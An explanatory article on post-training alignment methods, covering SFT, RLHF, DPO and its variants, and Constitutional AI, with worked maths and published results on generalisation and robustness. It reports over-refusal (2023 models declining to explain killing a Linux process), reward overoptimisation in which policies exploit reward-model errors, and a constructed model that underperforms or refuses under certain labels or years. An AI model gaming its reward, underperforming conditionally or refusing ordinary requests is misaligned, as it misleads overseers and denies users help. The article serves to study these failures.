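# Objectives of post-training alignment methods and their claims of generalisation and robustness

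## What post-training optimises and how its results are tested

Post-training covers all the changes developers make to a language model's weights after pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. In pre-training, the model processes a very large corpus, mostly from the web. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result, called a base model, holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions.

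*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both outputs start with the right name, but post-training changed the text that follows it.

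Developers also use post-training to determine how a model behaves, such as which requests it should refuse or how it should respond when a user insists on something false. They can train on only some of the situations that users will present. Papers in this field therefore tend to make two sorts of claim. Generalisation means that the model behaves well in situations unlike those in the training data. Robustness means that it still behaves well despite wrong labels, hostile prompts, more training or similar pressures. Judging either claim requires knowing what quantity the method increased or decreased, and on what data.

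### Policies, references and supervised fine-tuning

A prompt, written $x$, is the text that the model receives. A response, $y$, is the text that it generates, one token $y_t$ at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

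$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where it denotes a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Post-training papers use "policy" to mean the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Most also use a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, either for comparison or to limit how far the trained model moves from it.

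The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody supplies a target response for each prompt, and training raises the log-probability of that target, which amounts to lowering this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, the target is the single token "Paris", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.2. The loss is $-\ln 0.2$, about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22, and all other continuations together have the remaining 0.2. This is the same loss used in pre-training, except that developers mask the prompt, as Lambert describes, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users will ask.

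The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective does not specify who writes the target responses. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, learned from roughly ten thousand examples, mainly written by people. Tülu 3 learned from about a million, most of them generated by stronger models. Two SFT runs can therefore have the same objective but teach quite different things. SFT also provides no explicit information about which responses are bad, which is one reason developers follow it with preference optimisation. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes that order as common practice. Preference optimisation uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

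### Measuring how far a model has moved

Training that chases a score can drag a model a long way from where it began, so researchers need a number for the movement. They nearly always use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference model gives each of them 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

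$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

or about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two models gives a different answer, about 0.51, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although people in the field talk as if it were.

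With the trained policy in the first position, the measure increases most when the policy gives substantial probability to a response that was unlikely under the reference. If the reference had given the favoured answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, raising it to 0.9 would have produced a divergence of about 3.8 nats. A real model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

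RL methods subtract this quantity from the score. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, gives each response a number $r(x,y)$, and training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving the policy away from the reference model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used $\beta = 0.05$. At that value, the penalty for the move in the two-answer example is less than 0.02 units of reward, so it constrains the policy only weakly.

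### Where the responses come from

Two training runs with the same loss can differ in where their training text comes from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises the field around this difference. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, in its current state. All other data are off-policy, including human demonstrations, another model's output and samples saved from an earlier version of the model. External text can show the model behaviour it would hardly ever produce unaided, while its own samples expose the mistakes it actually makes.

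An offline method trains on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. The online/offline distinction overlaps with the on-policy/off-policy one but doesn't match it exactly, and researchers use the terms loosely. Suppose a team samples two responses per prompt from its SFT model, pays people to choose between them, and then trains the same SFT model on the saved pairs. Under the strict definition, the data are on-policy only until the first update changes the model. Lambert notes that preference-tuning researchers stretch "on-policy" to cover this case. The method is offline throughout because the set of responses never changes.

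### Five families of method

Most alignment methods fit one of five families. The last column of the table gives the main claim that proponents make, which may differ from what experiments support.

| Family | Source of the signal | A training example | Loss | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based | People who compare responses | A prompt with a chosen and a rejected response | A reward-model loss and then RL with a KL penalty, or a direct loss on the pair | Behaviour carries over across domains better than after SFT |
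| Principle-based | Written principles, which an AI model applies | A response and its revision, or a pair with the AI model's choice | SFT on the revisions, then the preference-based losses | Harmless behaviour with far fewer human labels |
| Contrastive | Two prompts that steer the model in opposite directions | One request with two responses; the steering prompt decides which counts as better | Usually the preference-based losses | Clearer differences within each pair, without human labels |
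| Crowd-feedback | Members of the public | Votes on principles, or ratings that record who gave them | Usually the losses of the families above | Behaviour that reflects a wider range of people |
| Weight-averaging | Whatever signal trained the component models | None of its own | None of its own; it takes the mean $\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \theta_m$ of $M$ models' weights | Better performance on shifted data and noisy labels, at the running cost of one model |

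Methods in different rows can share a loss, so the rows are not competing alternatives. Constitutional AI, the best-known principle-based method, has an RL stage with the same loss as training on human feedback, but an AI model that consults written principles provides the labels there. Zhao and colleagues accordingly put both in the same on-policy class and treat the feedback as a separate attribute. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which replaces human labellers with an AI model, writes its objective as $(1-\beta)$ times the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Dividing by $(1-\beta)$ gives the formula above with a rescaled coefficient.

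Methods from different families can also be combined. For example, developers could have a crowd draft principles, use an AI model to apply them to pairs generated from contrasting prompts, train several copies of a model on the result with RL, and average the copies. If the final model behaved well in a new situation, that alone would not show which component was responsible.

Published comparisons of post-training methods often change the data along with the loss. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues compared existing models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) against models that had then gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT models had imitated text from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The RLHF models started from those SFT models and learned from human choices between the SFT models' own outputs. The two groups therefore differed in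 loss, labels and the origin of the text. Kirk and colleagues also included a control, best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of sixteen SFT responses without any update to the policy. This separates the contribution of the reward model from that of RL. The control outperformed RLHF on summarisation but did worse on instruction following.

### Five tests under two names

Papers report "generalisation" or "robustness" on the strength of at least five different tests.

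The least demanding test of generalisation uses unseen prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. In the summarisation half of their study, Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on Reddit posts and tested them on other Reddit posts. A good score on such a test rules out little beyond plain memorisation.

When the same summarisers were tested in a new domain, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, every method's score fell. RLHF still scored higher than SFT, but the drop from Reddit to news was about the same for both. On instruction following, the drops were again similar for a moderate shift, and RLHF's was much smaller only on the hardest set, where each prompt contained several dependent steps. RLHF therefore generalised better than SFT throughout that study if generalisation is measured by score, but only in part of it if measured by the size of the drop. The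 study used small models from 2023 and GPT-4 as the judge, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems. Newer work has the same ambiguity between score and drop.

Results also depend on whether the reward model or the policy is tested. Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that existing RLHF methods deteriorate when the task differs much from the preference data, and report that their robust training makes reward models more accurate on two unfamiliar datasets. However, an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation study, the reward model picked the human-preferred summary 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% on news. They regard this as near-perfect transfer, given how much annotators disagree about news summaries, but the policies still did worse on news.

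In adversarial testing, people search for prompts that make the model misbehave. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model ends up complying with. Average behaviour is a poor guide to this rate because an attacker can try many wordings. If a model complies with one harmful request in a thousand when the wording varies at random, an attacker who tries a thousand independent wordings has a 63% chance of at least one success. Tests also need to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Lambert's examples of over-refusal include chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

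A reward model only approximates what people want, so heavy optimisation against it leads a policy to responses that score higher than they should. The score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines, which researchers call overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task by the same measure. In overoptimisation, the measure itself was flawed from the start. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trace the problem to the fixed preference dataset. As the policy changes, its responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data, and the rewards become unreliable.

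A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, recounted by Lambert, shows that this can happen without any change of domain. They trained two reward models, each on half of one preference dataset, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score on that reward model no longer raised its score on the other. Both reward models were trained on the same kinds of prompts and labels, so testing them on held-out pairs before RL began would have given little warning.

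None of these tests shows what happens when someone trains the finished model again, which changes its weights and may make the earlier measurements inapplicable. The behaviours that persist through further training may be wanted or unwanted. Lambert observes, for example, that over-refusal can be much harder to remove from a released chat model than to avoid by starting from the base model.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case in which several of these tests give different results. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts that mixed two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt carries the label "Distribution: A" and refuses under "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are identical under both labels.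 After fine-tuning, the model spoke as each character about half the time and scored 0.40 under either label. They then ran RL only on prompts with label A, rewarding correct answers.

Accuracy on held-out questions with label A rose to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, so training had worked when judged on unseen prompts of the same kind. Accuracy fell to zero with label B, because RL had made the model answer as Alice every time, and Alice refuses under B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the drop was not due to missing knowledge. The pattern also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter version of the model. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail this way and present it as an existence proof, so the result does not show how often ordinary post-training does anything similar.

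A further experiment used the same construction with year labels from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Another round of training on 2026 tasks fixed the underperformance for 2026 but not for 2027. A developer who retrained such a model every year and tested it on that year's tasks would record an improvement each time while still deploying a model that fails on the next year's tasks.

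## Learning from preference pairs: reward models and direct losses

Preference pairs record choices, but the RL objective needs a number for every response. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other:

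$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. When the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time.

To learn the scores, developers typically take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on preference pairs. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

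$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores it 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing.

Human choices may not fit this model. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The model then scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, so A is 2 points above C and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates, even though the majority ranks the answers consistently. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this misfit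 by adding up the log-odds around triangles of three responses. They prove that a larger network can get closer to the best available scores but can't remove the misfit.

### The best policy for a given reward

Once they have a reward model, developers optimise the policy against the KL-penalised objective given earlier. For one prompt, it is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

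This has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, produces one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

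The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.5 under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The better answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and the other's by 1. The products, 3.69 and 0.5, normalise to 0.88 and 0.12. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the better answer's factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the worse answer's probability is close to zero.

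The optimal policy depends on the reference model as well as the reward. If the reference model had given the better answer a probability of only 0.01, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would give it about 0.07. An answer the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. Developers therefore approach the optimum by RL, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO repeats a cycle. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the procedure subtracts $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each score. It then estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each token, meaning how much better things went than expected at that point, usually with the help of a second trained network that predicts future reward. The update maximises

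$$\min\big(q_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad q_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the responses. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain in that cycle. The clipping limits each step, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

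Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the sampling but does without the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four have the same reward, the group provides no reward signal.

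### Overoptimisation

The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows how a small error in the reward model can ruin a policy. Suppose that the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 0.50, a poor answer 0.49 and a flawed but impressive answer 0.01. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model gives them scores of 1, 0 and 3. Lowering $\beta$ changes the optimal policy as follows:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence from the reference (nats) | Average reward-model score | Average true value |
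|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 4.45 | 2.97 | 0.02 |

At first, most of the gain comes from no longer giving the poor answer, and the responses really improve. With a weaker penalty, the model mostly gives the flawed answer, even though the reference model rarely gave it.

Raheja and Pochhi recount in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) how researchers found this pattern in early scaling studies of trained language models. The researchers used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained others on its labels, so they could track both the proxy score and the "true" one. They studied policies trained against a separate reward model. Methods without one have a version of the same problem, but it arises differently.

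### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs several large models at once, and its developers must generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the preference pairs directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the optimal policy above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

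The sum $Z(x)$ is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss therefore cancels it. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big), \qquad u_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

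Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since the start of training. Multiplying each by $\beta$ gives that response's implicit reward, and the difference between the two rewards is the margin. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs the model still gets wrong count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

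In the DPO paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based training. The two methods' optimal policies are guaranteed to coincide only if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences and training reaches the global optimum. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at that optimum. During training, DPO does not measure how far the policy's whole distribution has moved from the reference model's.

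### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowered that of the worse one by 3, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

Now suppose that the changes are −1 and −6, so the better answer has become less likely. The margin is still $0.1 \times (-1 - (-6)) = 0.5$, and the loss is still 0.474.

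Suppose both answers started with a probability of 0.10, leaving 0.80 for all other responses. After the first pair of changes, the better answer has 0.74, the worse one 0.005 and everything else 0.26. After the second pair, the better answer has 0.04, the worse one almost nothing and everything else 0.96, so a user would nearly always receive a response absent from the preference data. The loss does not constrain which of those responses gained probability, so they could be rewordings of the better answer or something far worse. A method that samples from the current policy would generate and score them, which training on a fixed set of pairs cannot do.

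*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states that DPO keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities near the reference ratio, but doesn't keep each answer's own probability near its reference value. Wills and colleagues prove that lowering the loss towards its minimum raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference model. The preferred answer may not become more likely than before, or even more likely than the other answer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability per token for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

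Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiment, a model says in one word whether it agrees with a statement. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred word and one rejected word. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings of "yes" gained the probability.

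Their explanation comes from how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the prompt as a vector and scores each token by how well the token's own vector aligns with it. DPO moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token, and the vector of a token with the opposite meaning can align with it.

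For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. The score is $H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$, where $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the positions of the preferred response and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. They trained models on subsets of the UltraFeedback dataset with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability the higher a subset's score was, and gained probability when the score was low. The amount of text that differed between the two responses did not predict the effect.

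The most serious result was that DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better than non-refusals. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the better one. The model already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and DPO mostly taught it to prefer one refusal over another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and results for both models were similar on held-out prompts. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the drop.

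Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, solved the problem and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented the drop in refusals, but with smaller gains. The model itself had generated the responses in the original pairs, so on-policy sampling had not prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves ordinary instruction following, which suggests that falling probabilities of preferred responses are frequently harmless there.

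### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

Several later losses change one or more parts of DPO. In the table, $u_w$ and $u_l$ mean the same as in the DPO loss above, while $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the two responses' average log-probabilities per token under the current policy, without a reference model.

| Method | Loss | Main change | Problem it was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_w-u_l)\big)$ | – | The cost and instability of RL |
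| IPO | $\big(u_w-u_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | A finite target for the gap | Overfitting to one-sided preferences |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(u_w-z_0))\big]$ for a good response, $\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-u_l))\big]$ for a bad one | Separate labels instead of pairs | The scarcity of paired data |
| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{o_w}{o_l}\big)$, where $o=\frac{e^{\bar\ell}}{1-e^{\bar\ell}}$ | An SFT term plus an odds ratio | The need for a separate SFT stage and a reference model |
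| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)-\gamma\big)$ | Average log-probability and a required margin | The mismatch between training and generation |

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced **IPO** (identity preference optimisation) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They examined the case where the data show people always choosing one answer over another. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite score gap, and the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer works.

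Preference labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent annotators will all choose it about half the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair. Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some accidental protection against overfitting to such labels, because it underfits in practice. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

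The main account of overoptimisation in direct losses is that the implicit reward can grow without limit, even though there is no separate score to exploit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says that this unbounded reward can outweigh the KL term, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that DPO has no natural stopping point. Developers can stop training early, or they can use IPO, which sets a target for the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses and raises the loss when the gap exceeds that target.

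At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. IPO gives zero loss when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change by +2 and −3, but also when they change by −1 and −6. It therefore limits the gap without preventing the preferred answer from becoming less likely, and Razin and colleagues saw falling probabilities under IPO too. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), the single target also strengthens training on pairs where the true difference is small and weakens it on pairs where the difference is large.

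*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) identifies a limit that DPO and IPO share when the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. It proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that minimising a loss of this type cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without moving the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

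DPO can move a policy away from human preference rates that the reference model already matches. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, and the reference model produces the two in that proportion. Both implicit rewards start at zero, so DPO initially predicts that people choose A 50% of the time, and training must raise A's reward relative to B's to match the data. At $\beta = 1$, the resulting policy gives A a probability of 88%. Whether this shift is harmful depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues consider a policy ideal if it mirrors the spread of human preferences, but a developer who wants the more popular answer would welcome it. The KL-regularised objective has the same optimum, so training a separate reward model would not by itself avoid the shift.

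**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on individual responses labelled good or bad. Such data are plentiful because products routinely collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss uses $z_0$, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, as that point. Developers can adjust the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to compensate when one label is much rarer than the other.

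KTO scores each response separately, so it gives the two tied cases above slightly different losses. With both weights at 1 and $z_0 = 1$, the total loss is 0.876 for changes of +2 and −3, and 0.882 for changes of −1 and −6.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made KTO's training data by splitting preference pairs. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. As a control, they tested an offline version of PPO that gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. So on the smaller models, fine-grained learned rewards added little beyond the effect of the loss function's shape.

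**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) addresses a problem in SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses only and found that rejected responses also became more likely. Both kinds of response share a dialogue style, and SFT has no term that makes the rejected ones less likely. ORPO keeps the SFT loss and adds a small penalty based on the ratio of the two responses' odds. If the average per-token probabilities are 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.25 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 1/3, their ratio is 3, and the penalty before weighting is 0.288. Hong and colleagues used weights between 0.1 and 0.25 on their larger models. Unlike DPO, ORPO has an SFT term that increases the loss when the chosen response becomes less likely.

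**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) addresses a mismatch that Meng and colleagues found after DPO. DPO's loss uses the ratio of the model's probabilities to a reference model's, but the model generates text from its own probabilities alone. SimPO therefore compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. It divides by length because a long response has a lower total log-probability than a short one of the same quality. When Meng and colleagues left the division out, models drifted towards longer and worse responses. The constant $\gamma$ sets the minimum margin by which the chosen response should beat the rejected one. With averages of −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474.

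SimPO has no KL term. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from the reference model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the tendency of large models to keep what they know. Those are properties of a training run, so another run with the same loss could drift further. The average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can also both fall, since the loss depends only on their difference.

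### Manacá-1B: near-perfect training metrics and no refusals

A Brazilian project provides an unusually clear example of training that successfully optimises a direct loss but doesn't produce the intended behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The first used pairs from an existing dataset and led to over-optimisation. The third used about 28,400 pairs from other developers, but the model still complied with harmful requests.

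The second attempt trained the project's first-generation model with $\beta = 0.1$ on pairs that set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model itself had given. A run of 24 steps barely changed the model. A run of 153 steps brought accuracy on the training pairs to about 1.0 and the average margin to 1.03, but the model refused none of the 16 held-out harmful requests when the team let it respond freely.

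The preferred answers gained probability here. Their average implicit reward was +0.85, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a rise of 8.5 in log-probability, or a factor of about 4,900 in probability. The harmful answers fell to about a sixth of their earlier probability. But even after a 4,900-fold increase, a refusal that began at one in a billion would still be unlikely, at about one in 200,000.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a related result for IPO. The loss can reach zero while the worse answer remains more likely than the better one, if the reference model started with a large enough gap in that direction. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model must make the worse answer more than about 150 times as likely as the better one. The average change in the Manacá run would reverse a preference of up to about 30,000 to 1 between two specific texts,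 but the probabilities of whole responses can easily differ by more than that.

Menezes and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, which they did not test directly. DPO's metrics compare two complete texts supplied to the model, whereas in free generation the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses or complies. If the model's tendency to comply is strong and the dataset is small, the metrics can become perfect without those tokens changing enough to produce a refusal. The sample is also small, so zero refusals in sixteen requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%, though that is still far below the success that the training accuracy implied.

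The project eventually taught a model to refuse using SFT. This second-generation model was trained on 1,539 examples whose target response was a refusal, mixed with helpful and general data, and it refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests. The run differed from the failed DPO attempt in its starting model and data as well as its loss, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

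## Turning written principles into a training signal

The losses described so far depend on existing labels. A developer who wants different behaviour has to collect new ones, and nobody can read tens of thousands of individual choices as a statement of what the model should do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to solve both problems by writing a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and having a language model apply it in place of human labels for harmlessness.

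### From a harmful draft to a training target

The method starts with a model that has been trained on human feedback to be helpful but has not been trained to be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model drafts a reply recommending an app called VeryEasyHack (an invented product). The researchers then add a pre-written instruction to identify ways the draft is harmful, unethical or illegal. In its critique, the model says that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. The researchers then instruct it to rewrite the draft without the harmful content. In the revision, the model strongly advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

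For training, Bai and colleagues pair the original request with the revision and discard the draft, the critique and both instructions. They apply the ordinary SFT loss with the revision as the target. The training examples don't contain the principle, and the model learns to produce in one step an answer that previously took three.

They ran the cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harm, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep the result helpful.

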